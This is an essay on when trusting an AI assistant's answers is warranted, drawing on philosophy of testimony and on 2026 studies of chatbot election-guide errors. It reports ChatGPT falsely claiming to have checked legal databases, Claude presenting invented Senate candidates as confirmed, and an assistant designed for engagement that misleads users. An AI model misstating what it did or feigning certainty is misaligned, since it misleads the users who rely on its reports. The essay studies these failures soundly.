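# When it is warranted to trust what an AI assistant says

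## What it means to take someone's word, and when that is warranted

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Many people use one to find out what is true. Suppose a tenant's landlord has kept her deposit, and she asks an assistant whether local law allows this. She has never read a statute and could not tell whether an interpretation of one was sound. The assistant answers that the landlord has missed a deadline and owes her the money, so she writes to him demanding it. She has accepted a claim about the law and acted on it, and her only evidence for it is the assistant's answer.

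Philosophers studied this way of forming beliefs long before there were computers. They use the word *testimony* for anything a speaker says, in or out of court, when it is taken as a reason to believe it. Robin Hill, in a column for Communications of the ACM, gives the examples of knowing one's birthday from one's parents and learning the way to a restaurant from a man on the corner. Believing something on a source's word, without checking it oneself, is *epistemic trust*. Such trust is *warranted* when good enough grounds support it, whether or not the belief turns out to be true. The tenant may be right about her deposit only by luck, while a patient who reasonably believes a careful doctor may still be wrong. Whether a machine can testify is a separate dispute, and most of what follows applies to any source that a person cannot check.

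*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Hardwig begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them but not for all, partly for lack of time. After struggling unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, he also suspects that he could never follow the evidence for relativity however long he tried. But he has good reason to believe that a physicist who has done the inquiry has good reasons for her conclusions. His evidence is directly about her and only indirectly about physics. Hardwig argues that a person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

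Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved the particles they were studying. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article, so they took one another's word for it. Hardwig adds that such a chain must end with someone who has the evidence. The answer on the tenant's screen must likewise trace back to people who have read the law, and she needs a reason to think that no errors were introduced along the way.

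### Evidence first, or belief by default

Hardly anyone denies that people learn from testimony. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) describes the debate as one over the "how" and "when". Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, and that this evidence must not rest on testimony. They are called reductionists because they think warrant from testimony reduces to warrant from perception, memory and inference.

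In *Of Miracles* (1748), the classic statement on testimony, Hume argues that no one can see in advance any connection between a sentence and a fact, so the only ground for believing witnesses is the experience that facts usually match their reports. If experience had not shown that people remember fairly well, tend to tell the truth and feel shame when caught in a lie, nobody would have reason to believe them. Belief should therefore be proportionate to that experience. It should be weaker when reports of that kind have often been false, and when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too forcefully.

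Hardly anyone has made the observations needed to establish that testimony is reliable. C. A. J. Coady pressed this point in 1992, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates it with an example. I ask Bill whether Alice tells the truth, then ask Carly about Bill, and sooner or later I have to rely on Alice again. No ordinary person has confirmed enough history, medicine or biology at first hand to know that testimony on those subjects is generally sound.

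Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, concedes that nobody can prove from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, but argues that nobody has to, because a hearer only ever needs to judge whether to trust a particular speaker about a particular statement. The speaker is trustworthy about the statement if she is sincere and competent, where competent means that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be so. Ordinary knowledge of people is enough to assess both. The hearer watches for signs of lying, mostly without noticing, and may presume sincerity as long as none appear. She may presume competence only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On harder subjects, she needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Fricker argues that excusing the hearer from this work would be "an epistemic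 charter for the gullible".

Non-reductionists do excuse her, because they hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her by default, unless she has a *defeater*, a reason to stop believing a source she would otherwise be entitled to believe. Thomas Reid argued for this view in 1764, in a work reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He thought people are naturally inclined to tell the truth (even great liars do so a hundred times for each lie) and have a matching inclination to believe what others tell them. He argued that if belief in testimony came from experience, small children would have the least of it and worldly adults the most, but the reverse is true. He also thought that a hearer who waited for reasons to believe would find them for hardly a thousandth of what he hears.

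An opponent can object that this is only psychology, and that a natural habit may still lead people wrong. Reid's defence is that no one has independently established that the senses are reliable either, yet everyone goes on using them. Coady added that people can learn what words mean only if speakers mostly use them truly, so if a community's reports never matched the facts, an outsider could not recognise them as reports. In 1993, Tyler Burge based the default of trust on reason. He argued that an intelligible statement is ordinarily the sign of a rational source and that rational sources tend towards truth, so a person may accept what she understands unless she has stronger reasons against it.

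Each side has an awkward case to explain. Suppose that visitors from another planet drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no defeater, and believing the notebook would still be foolish. That is hard for the non-reductionist. The reductionist has trouble with three-year-olds, who learn from their parents without any evidence about their parents' reliability, and with the traveller who asks a stranger for directions. There is also experimental work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, suggesting that people are poor at telling when a particular statement is false. This last point seems the most damaging to Fricker, since her hearer earns the right to believe a stranger largely by watching for signs, and the watching may achieve little. (Other experimenters dispute the finding.)

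Like the notebook, an assistant's answers are in good English but come from something the reader has no long acquaintance with. Hume's principle still applies, because it requires only an observed match between reports and facts. But centuries of dealing with people are no guide to a program that a company released last month, so someone has to start a new count of how often its answers match the facts, and keep a separate count for each kind of question. Fricker's version is stricter still. Both of her presumptions rest on what everybody knows about human beings, and nobody grows up with a comparable working knowledge of chatbots.

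Non-reductionism seems to make trust in an assistant easier to justify, and Burge's version may do so, since the assistant's answers are intelligible. Reid's version, though, needs both of his principles. Users are still disposed to believe what they are told, but the propensity to tell the truth that made this a good disposition was a fact about people. Even if the default does extend to assistants, a user who has heard that they sometimes invent things has a defeater, or something close to one, and needs positive evidence to overcome it. The two theories therefore give an informed adult much the same advice. They disagree about a child who has heard nothing bad about the program and believes what it says about volcanoes, since a non-reductionist, unlike Fricker, can count that belief as warranted.

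Some philosophers take a middle position. Jennifer Lackey holds that the speaker must in fact be reliable and that the hearer must have enough reason for belief not to be irrational. This view fits AI assistants rather well because it separates the assistant's reliability from the user's reasons for trusting it, which are easy to confuse.

### Trust, reliance and the good informant

Everyday talk of "trusting" an assistant also blurs the distinction between trust and *reliance*, which Annette Baier drew in her 1986 paper "Trust and Antitrust". We rely on a thermometer when we count on it to work, but trusting a person, in Baier's sense, means counting on her goodwill. A friend who lies therefore betrays us, while a thermometer that breaks only disappoints us. People can also rely on a person without trusting him in this way. Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock, and if he had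 slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

The philosopher Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that a chatbot does not have beliefs in the usual sense, so it can be neither sincere nor insincere, and the trust that one person has in another is out of place. When an online shop's website lists a product as out of stock, he believes it, plans accordingly and would tell anyone who asked. He asks whether he could believe a chatbot even to that extent. Epistemic trust, as defined above, requires no more than this, and a person can have it towards something she merely relies on. The comparison with instruments leaves out the maker's interests. The maker of a thermometer seldom has any reason to want it to read warm, but the people at the company behind an assistant have interests in what users come to believe, and they can betray a user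 even if the program cannot.

Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) adds that a good informant must be right and also *recognisable* as likely to be right, by some feature that the inquirer can detect and that goes along with being right. Craig imagines people who do not yet have a concept of knowledge but badly need true beliefs about their surroundings, and works out what they would want from an informant. If two strangers stand at a fork in the road and only one of them knows the way, a traveller who cannot tell which one is no better off for meeting them.

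An AI assistant can become more accurate without making it easier for users to tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a company improves its model until 99 answers in 100 are correct. The user is much better off on average. But if the wrong answer looks exactly like the others, she can't tell when to doubt it, and the more she relies on the assistant, the less likely she is to check.

### How far a statement should move belief

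Probability theory gives a way to put a size on all this. Write *p* for the claim. Then

$$\text{odds after hearing } p = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{source says } p \mid p \text{ is true})}{P(\text{source says } p \mid p \text{ is false})}$$

The fraction, called the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more likely the source is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. Suppose the tenant starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the landlord owes her the money. The source answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. It will therefore say "he owes it" with probability 0.9 if he does and 0.1 if he doesn't, so the ratio is 9. If it says he owes the money, her odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

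If the same source makes a claim that was very unlikely to begin with, at odds of 1 to 99, the ratio is still 9. The odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so the claim is still probably false, with about an 8% chance of being true. Hume gave a similar example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume held that the prince reasoned justly, because nothing in his experience resembled water turning solid and only very strong testimony could overcome that. The prince was wrong about frost, which shows that a warranted belief can be false.

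The likelihood ratio also differs from *reliability*, the share of a source's statements on a given kind of question that are true. A forecaster in a desert who predicts a dry day every day has a reliability of 95% if 95 days in 100 are dry. But he is just as likely to predict a dry day when a storm is coming, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his forecast should not change anyone's belief. An overall accuracy figure for an assistant can mislead in the same way. The tenant also needs to know how often the assistant would say that the landlord owes her money when he does not.

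### Why the usual ways of judging a source work badly on chatbots

To build an assistant, a company starts with a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text, including much of the internet, by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word comes next. In *post-training*, the company then trains the model towards preferred answers and character traits, partly by having people rate or label examples. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hired workers in Kenya through a subcontractor to tag offensive passages. When someone opens a chat, the model first receives a *system prompt*, instructions from the company or a developer that the user normally does not see. Many assistants can also search the web and give the model the pages they find before it writes its answer. A law textbook, a rater's taste, a line in the system prompt or a web page may therefore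 have influenced the tenant's answer, and she cannot tell from the answer which did.

Magnus argues that even full disclosure of these details would not let a user sensibly estimate how often the output is true. The rate varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and the company may change the model between conversations. When a notorious wrong answer disappears, the model may have improved in general, or somebody may have patched only that answer. So he considers whether each of the methods people already use to judge unfamiliar sources, especially online, works on chatbots.

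The first possible ground for trust is reputation. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has a model of discourse and no model of the world. He cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the opinions existed, it answered that it had looked them up in legal databases, to which it had no access. This example is weaker now that assistants can search such sources. Magnus also discusses an experiment in which a model trained only on records of the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that in a chatbot any such model sits inside a model of all discourse, where stray associations can disturb it. He may be right, but he concedes that learning to predict text can produce a model of something other than text, and how good that model is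 on a given subject has to be tested. A simpler and better objection to relying on reputation is that it attaches to a product's name, and the company can replace the system behind that name overnight.

Writing style is an even less reliable guide. A person who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so fluency is a fair sign of knowledge in people. A language model learns the style directly. If its writing is as confident and orderly when it is wrong as when it is right, an expert tone has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it almost no evidence that a claim is true. Hume counted hesitation as a reason to doubt a witness, but that test doesn't help with a model that shows no more hesitation when it is wrong.

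Readers can still reject an answer because it is implausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use, and it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the names that this is wrong. Accepting an answer because it sounds right is riskier, since a program trained to continue text in likely ways tends to make plausible errors, which this test won't catch.

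People also test a source on questions they can already answer and, if it does well, trust it on others. This is sensible with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the questioner's does. ChatGPT gave Magnus a pretty good account of inductive risk, the idea that the standard of proof for a claim should depend on how bad an error would be, but was then flatly wrong about the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. He used a 2023 version, whose error rate is no guide to current models. The method works only if accuracy on one question predicts accuracy on related ones, and a user who has tested only the first question cannot tell whether it does.

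The remaining option is to cross-check the answer against a second source. If two independent sources agree and each has a likelihood ratio of 9, the ratios multiply to 81, and even odds become 81 to 1. This works only if the sources are independent. Asking the same chatbot twice adds little, because whatever caused the first mistake is likely to cause it again, and other chatbots that have learned from much the same text may share its mistakes. A library or a lawyer is a better second source, but Magnus asks why someone who is going to consult one would use the chatbot at all. One answer is that checking is often quicker than searching. The tenant could take the name of the statute to an advice office and have her answer in ten minutes, whereas finding the statute herself might have taken a weekend. Magnus doubts that many people will check. Most already rely on the internet without comparing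 it with anything else, and he expects that people who want a quick answer from a chatbot will often do the same.

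## Can a machine give its word? The teacher who does not believe her lesson

People who take someone's word usually assume that the speaker believes what she says, but an AI assistant may not believe anything. It therefore matters whether hearers can gain knowledge from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says. Jennifer Lackey devised a thought experiment to show that they can.

Her example, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is a fourth-grade teacher called Stella. She is a devout Christian who has believed in creationism since she was very young. She readily admits that the scientific evidence against it is overwhelming and that she believes it on faith alone. But she doesn't think she should impose her faith on her pupils, and she thinks a teacher has a duty to present whatever the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable sources in the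 library, prepares her notes, and tells the class that modern *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, which the pupils believe on her word.

Lackey argues that the pupils now know this. Stella does not, because a person cannot know what she does not believe. Many philosophers had held that a speaker can pass on only the knowledge she has, as someone in a bucket brigade can pass on only the bucket in her hands. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words. Philosophy Now's review of her book *Learning from Words* contrasts this position with the dominant view that they learn from the speaker's beliefs. According to Zimmerman's (2008) review of the same book, the testimony must still meet three conditions: it must be reliable, which roughly means that what the speaker says is usually true; safe, which means that it could not easily have been false; and sensitive, which means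 that she would not have said it if it were false.

If Lackey is right, the tenant with the missing deposit could learn tenancy law from an assistant that believes nothing, as long as its statements about that law meet the same standard.

Paul Faulkner accepts that the pupils know but denies that Stella is the source of their knowledge. He thinks it came from someone further back, such as the biologists whose work she read, and that she only passed it on. This is close to Hardwig's point that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. On Faulkner's view, an assistant could pass on what lawyers already know, but not a conclusion it was the first to reach. Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which nobody in the chain believes the claim. Three religious physicists each set out to show that a certain particle does not exist, because its existence would count against a tenet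 of their faith. One of them observes it. The other two repeat the experiment and referee the paper for *Nature*, and Stella teaches the result in a high school physics class. None of the four believes that the particle exists, yet it is hard to deny that the class has learned that it does.

Robert Audi's objection is more troubling for chatbots. If Stella would teach anything the school required, pupils who rely on her word alone do not know that what she says is true, because she might easily have told them something false. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths, they may know, but not from her testimony alone. Lackey can reply that Stella follows the evidence, not the head teacher. Whether one can say the same of an assistant depends on how its company trained it. The tenant may get the same correct answer today from a model trained to state what the evidence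 supports as from one trained to state what the company prefers, and she could not tell the two models apart.

The example is also limited in what it can show about machines. Stella lacks one belief, but her many others, about fossils, libraries and what counts as evidence, keep her lesson accurate. Carter and Nickel contrast her with Ian, an eight-year-old whose father has laryngitis. Ian phones the internet provider for him and repeats the instructions without understanding them, and his father fixes the connection. Ian is useful because he repeats the message accurately, much as a voicemail machine would. An assistant composes new sentences, so accurate copying cannot explain why they are true. If it has no beliefs at all, judgement like Stella's cannot explain it either. Something else must then keep the assistant accurate, and the thought experiment does not show what.

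### The pupil who feels betrayed

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, published in *Synthese* in August, Pritchard (2026) uses the same teacher to argue that nobody should trust a chatbot as they would a person. He starts from Baier's distinction between trust and reliance, and argues that to deserve trust, an informant must at least present what he believes to be true. A liar who tells the truth by mistake has still betrayed his hearer. In Pritchard's example, a pupil gives up the creationism she was raised with because of an inspiring science teacher, then discovers that the teacher believed none of the lessons and gave the official line because her job demanded it. Pritchard expects the pupil to feel betrayed, although he agrees that she was right to rely on the lessons.

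On his account, generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, cannot meet even this minimal condition. It has learned from so many examples of human reasoning that it imitates reasoning well, but he argues that imitating reasoning is different from doing it, and that the system does not understand the language it produces. It therefore can neither believe nor disbelieve what it says, and in this respect a chatbot is more like a thermometer than a liar. People who trust it as they would a person are showing the "ELIZA effect", named after a 1960s chatbot, in which humanlike output leads users to assume that there is thought behind it.

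Lackey and Pritchard do not contradict each other here. She asks whether the pupils know, and he asks whether the teacher deserves their trust. A pupil might know how her species evolved and feel betrayed as well. Even if Pritchard's argument is sound, then, it does not settle whether the tenant may believe her assistant as she would believe a thermometer. (He denies that too, on the separate ground that generative AI is reliable but could too easily be wrong.)

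Pritchard also changes the teacher. Lackey's Stella presents what the evidence supports, out of a duty she accepts, whereas Pritchard's teacher repeats what her employer dictates, so her pupil has an obvious complaint. Stella's pupil would probably be surprised to learn that she is a creationist, but it is less clear that Stella has let the pupil down, since she chose the lesson with care and for the right reasons. If that pupil has no complaint, then an informant can be trustworthy without presenting what she believes, and the argument fails whatever is true of machines.

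### Do language models understand or believe anything?

Pritchard's premise about understanding is also open to dispute. He argues partly from image-reading systems, which can describe one picture correctly and be wildly wrong about another that looks identical to the human eye. His source for this dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. He takes such errors to show that the system does not see what is in the picture. They do show that it processes images very differently from people, but it could still grasp something unless the human way is the only way. Pritchard writes of a "general consensus" that generative AI lacks genuine understanding, though he concedes some dissent in a footnote and recommends a survey of the subject with the word "debate" in its title.

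Much of that dissent comes from functionalism, the theory that a state counts as a belief because of what causes it, how it combines with other states and what behaviour it leads to, whatever it is made of. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that functionalism seems to allow for mental states in AI, and that the philosophers Cappelen and Dever are optimistic even about present-day systems. (Bell presumes the opposite for now, without claiming certainty.) A functionalist would look inside the model for states that play the role of beliefs. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, cite research by Marks and Tegmark on how models internally represent true and false statements, and take it as a sign that models could learn to recognise their own false outputs. If a state of that kind also helped determine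 what a model said, it would be at least a modest candidate for a belief.

Even if a model can give its word, the user would gain less than one might expect. A model that has beliefs can still say things it does not believe, for example because training rewarded a different answer. Pritchard's condition would then apply to the model, and someone would have to find out whether it met that condition.

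Other philosophers credit machines with testimony without asking whether they believe what they say. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) describes an argument by Green that beliefs acquired from machines need no separate category, because they have the same content and standing as beliefs acquired from people, come from the same abilities in the hearer and feel the same to her. Fricker, by contrast, classes the automated voice that announces trains at a station as "fake testimony", because it sounds like a person making statements when nobody is making any. Green's argument concerns only the hearer. The assurance view of testimony starts from the speaker, and the automated voice and a person do differ as speakers.

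### Taking responsibility for what one says

Suppose the tenant's sister, a housing lawyer, tells her that the landlord owes her the money. If he disputes it, the tenant can ask her sister why she said so. According to the assurance view, the sister gave the tenant a reason to believe the claim by making herself answerable for it.

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that when a speaker tells someone something, she explicitly takes responsibility for its truth, and that this makes her words a reason to believe it. Such a reason differs from ordinary evidence because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person can assure someone of something only intentionally, whereas a fingerprint in an ice cream shop shows that someone was there even if he didn't mean to leave it.

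Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation. When a woman tells a man that it is noon, she intends him to gain a right to believe it simply by recognising that she is offering him one. If he declines because he doubts her rather than her watch, he slights her. The same doubt would not necessarily be a slight if he had only overheard her telling someone else. In return, she is obliged to give her reasons if he demands them, and if she has none, he can blame her for misleading him.

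Philosophers call the hearer's side of this arrangement "passing the buck." Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* gives the example of a man who takes his friend Frost's word that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If someone challenges his belief, he can refer the challenger to Frost instead of searching the shelves himself.

A guarantee does not make a statement true, since the speaker may be lying, careless or incompetent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Lackey's case of an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. She knows as much about your friend as you do and has no more reason for doubt. Nobody has assured her of anything, yet her belief seems as good as yours. This is a persuasive objection to the idea that the assurance itself supplies the warrant. Nickel explains that responsibility can still help indirectly.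 A speaker who expects people to hold her to account will try to say only what she can support, and a hearer who understands this has an extra reason to believe her.

Assurance does not always require belief either. Nickel, drawing on Hinchman's later work, considers a woman who assures a man that some leftovers are safe to eat. She can properly do so without believing it herself, as long as she knows that the claim meets his standards. By the same reasoning, Stella can vouch for her biology lesson, because she could produce the books that support it if a parent asked. So Stella fares better on the assurance view than on Pritchard's, and the problem that the assurance view raises for chatbots comes from something other than a lack of belief.

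### Who could answer for a chatbot's answer?

A model can produce the words of an assurance. If the tenant asks it to justify its claim about the deposit, it will offer reasons, and if she insists, it may write that it is sure. But according to Freiman, most theorists of testimony require a speaker whom others can hold to norms, and Fricker makes the teller responsible for the truth of what she asserts. Pritchard observes that chatbots usually withdraw a false claim as soon as a user points it out, but by the time the tenant complains, she has already sent her letter. A lawyer who gave false advice and then withdrew it would lose a client, or at least some standing with her sister, while the model has nothing comparable to lose. Training a model to be as careful as an accountable speaker would be valuable because it would make the model more reliable, but it would not make the model responsible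 for what it says.

The company is a better candidate, because it can pay compensation, lose customers and correct the product. Freiman wants to keep the engineers and institutions behind these systems in view as responsible and accountable. But being responsible for a product is different from vouching for a particular sentence. A railway has approved the words of its recorded announcements, and a passenger who misses a train because of one can complain to the railway. Nobody at the AI company had read the tenant's answer when it appeared on her screen. Heersmink and colleagues use the philosopher Grindrod's term "epistemic responsibility gap" for a related problem. With most instruments, some expert understands the workings well enough to assure everyone else that the instrument is reliable. No expert can give that blanket assurance for a large language model, since even specialists often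 cannot explain why a given question produced a given answer. A company could still give a narrower assurance by testing its assistant on deposit disputes in one country, publishing the error rate and promising to compensate people harmed by wrong answers. People would then be vouching for the system, and the tenant could pass responsibility for the answer to them.

Without such a promise, perhaps nobody has given the tenant their word. She is then in much the same position as Evelyn, except that there is no friend in the room. She may treat the answer as evidence, possibly good evidence, but when the landlord disputes it, she will have to defend it herself.

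### Neither a witness nor a thermometer

Freiman proposes a separate category, *technology-based beliefs*, for what people learn from sources that are not human but produce content in natural language. Philosophers who study beliefs based on instruments ask whether a fuel gauge works and whether the driver has read it correctly, but they have little to say about a source that produces whole sentences, whose content needs examining too. Testimony covers sentences but, on the usual view, only those of persons, who have intentions. Freiman also rejects the suggestion that a chatbot delivers the joint testimony of everyone whose writing it learned from. Those people never intended to tell the tenant anything, and treating them as the speakers would draw attention away from the algorithms and the people who built them.

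Bell objects to a later version of Freiman's idea on the grounds that naming a category does not tell anyone when to rely on what falls under it. Bell proposes reasoning as if the AI were a human testifier, except where a known difference between the two affects the question. A layperson choosing between two human experts who disagree looks at their track records, their interests and what other experts say, none of which requires looking into their minds. The same questions make sense for two chatbots. This seems the more useful advice, though it works less well for questions about sincerity, which Bell lists among the human traits with no counterpart in machines. Consistent with this approach, DuVall (2026) concludes in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that a language model can in limited circumstances count as a credible expert, but that a user is not justified in believing it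 merely on its word, as one believes an ordinary speaker.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthy AI without referring to a mind. As Heersmink and colleagues quote them, it is AI that meets "the norms associated with its proper functioning". On this view, to be trustworthy is to be disposed to do what one is obliged to do. A person's obligations may come from promises or a profession, while a machine's come from its function. An assistant whose function is to inform people ought to produce true statements, and it is trustworthy if it is disposed to do so, whether or not it has beliefs. A lucky run of correct answers would not be enough. Whether an assistant counts as trustworthy therefore depends greatly on its function. The tenant uses the assistant to find out the law, but if its makers designed it chiefly to keep her chatting, it could perform that function very well and still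 mislead her about the deadline.

Heersmink and colleagues classify chatbots as cognitive artifacts, things people make to help with remembering, calculating or finding out, such as calendars and navigation systems. For questions of fact they treat a chatbot as a "surrogate expert", which cannot testify but can direct people to what real experts have said. Their main worry is that a chatbot does not feel like an artifact in use. It writes "I", seems to think before it replies and follows the conversation, so users come to treat it as something close to another person. The exchange also runs so smoothly that they stop noticing the tool, as a carpenter stops noticing a hammer. The resulting trust has little to do with how accurate the answers are. Their examples come from 2023, when ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815, and current systems are much better informed. The worry still applies,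 because a pleasant conversation is no better evidence of accuracy now than it was then. They want developers to stop presenting these systems in ways that suggest a person, and to have them indicate what they are and are not good at. They admit that such reminders would interrupt the flow that makes a chatbot pleasant to use.

### What the tenant's belief would have to rest on

For Lackey, the tenant's warrant would depend mainly on whether the assistant's statements about deposits are reliable, though the tenant would also need some reason of her own to believe them. Simion and Kelp would want that reliability to come from a stable disposition in a system whose function is to inform her. Heersmink and colleagues would add evidence she can use herself, such as a track record or an expert assessment, to match her trust to the system's real competence. Freiman's category does not set a standard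 for warrant, but under it she would consider both the sentence and the technology that produced it, including the people responsible for that technology.

Pritchard would not let her base the belief on the assistant's word at all. He allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them, so her warrant would come partly from the statute or the advice office. Moran and Hinchman would look for someone who had told her that the landlord owes the money and would answer for it. If there were no such person, she would have to rely on the assistant's track record, as Hume would have advised.

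## Chatbot voter guides in 2026: how reliable a source must be

Journalists and researchers compiled track records of this kind before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Every voter helps choose a member of the House of Representatives for her congressional district, and many also vote for a senator, a governor and local officials, so the right list of candidates depends on her address. States United notes in *AI and Elections* that registration deadlines and postal ballot procedures also vary by place and change with every election, so a voter who gets the rules for the wrong year or state can miss her chance to vote.

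For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six popular chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county. Some of the more than 3,000 guides it analysed included races that did not exist. ChatGPT listed a Senate contest in Missouri, which had none that year. For an address in Wyoming, Claude began with "Here's what I can confirm" and named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the Senate, but Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Researchers call such inventions *hallucinations*.

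Congressional districts were easier to score, since every address has exactly one. The chatbots left the district out of 48% of the guides and got it wrong in 22% of the rest, so about 41% of all guides named the right district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave a wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. A wrong district is worse for voters than a missing one, because they can see that a missing district needs looking up, while a wrong one may lead them to compare candidates they cannot vote for.

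Some of the mistakes began on other websites. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, citing a site that had made the same mistake and that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced partnerships with the organisation Democracy Works to supply official voting information, but their chatbots still made these errors. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors, and paused its voter guides. Most of the guides included a warning that they might be wrong, often below hundreds of words of apparently precise detail.

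A larger study used shorter questions. Researchers at Dewey Digital took popular election searches from Google's autocomplete and put them, word for word, to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner 2026) describes about 152,000 answers covering 63 close races. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude did worst on these questions, with errors in about a third of its answers, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The products refused, failed or gave no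 answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and the companies objected. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic said that the researchers had put some of their questions to Claude through an API, a direct connection meant for software developers, so some of its safeguards may have been off. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's answers with and without the API in an internal check and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI complained about an experiment that deliberately sought a particular response. It seems to have meant NPR's own test, in which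 reporters pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, so its complaint does little to answer a study that used popular searches. Anthropic's objection is stronger, because a model's track record in one configuration may not hold in another.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

The Post's 22% and Gardner's 13.9% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that chatbots are worse at districts than at deadlines. The Post counted only the guides that named a district, so a chatbot could improve its score by leaving the district out whenever it was likely to be wrong. In Gardner's figure, a single bad fact makes the whole answer wrong. The Post also sampled addresses everywhere, while the Dewey researchers asked about close races, and the two teams tested different products. The rate also varied by question within the Dewey study, where only 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual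 error.

Other studies spread the numbers further. In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI had found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the election answers it collected from four chatbots. The words "at least one" matter a great deal here. If an answer contains *n* claims and each is true with probability *a*, independently of the others, then

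$$P(\text{every claim is true}) = a^n$$

With *a* = 0.97 and *n* = 10, this comes to about 0.74, so a chatbot that gets 97% of its claims right would make at least one mistake in about 26% of its ten-claim answers. If Forum AI's answers had each contained ten independent claims, about one false claim in 23 would have been enough to put an error in 36% of them.

In practice the claims are not independent. A guide that puts a voter in the wrong district will usually list the wrong House candidates too, so the mistakes are concentrated in fewer guides and more guides have none. In the extreme case, where every mistake falls in a guide that is entirely wrong, 97% of guides would be entirely right. Nobody can convert the error rate for single claims into the rate for whole guides, or the reverse, without knowing how the mistakes cluster. A voter who wants a single deadline needs to know how often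 the chatbot gets deadlines right, while one who plans to vote from the whole guide needs to know how often whole guides are right.

Whether any of these rates is good enough depends partly on what the voter would do otherwise. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters will spend hours researching in the county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot a year earlier, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate. Older results also suggest improvement. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that expert raters in a 2024 test judged about half of the answers inaccurate, including one from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. The questions were different, so this is only a rough comparison. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would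 handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false foreign narratives put to them. One interviewee thought a teacher would be ecstatic if students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

### Why 99% may not be enough

All this assumes that a source becomes fit for trust once it is right often enough. Pritchard denies that. His argument about belief, described earlier, was that nobody should trust a chatbot as they would a person. He has a second argument, which applies even to someone who treats the chatbot as an instrument:

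1. To know something, a person must have formed her belief in a way that could not easily have led to a false one.
2. If her only basis is a source's word, the source must therefore be one that could not easily have been wrong.
3. Generative AI is usually right but could easily have been wrong.
4. So nobody gains knowledge just by trusting generative AI.

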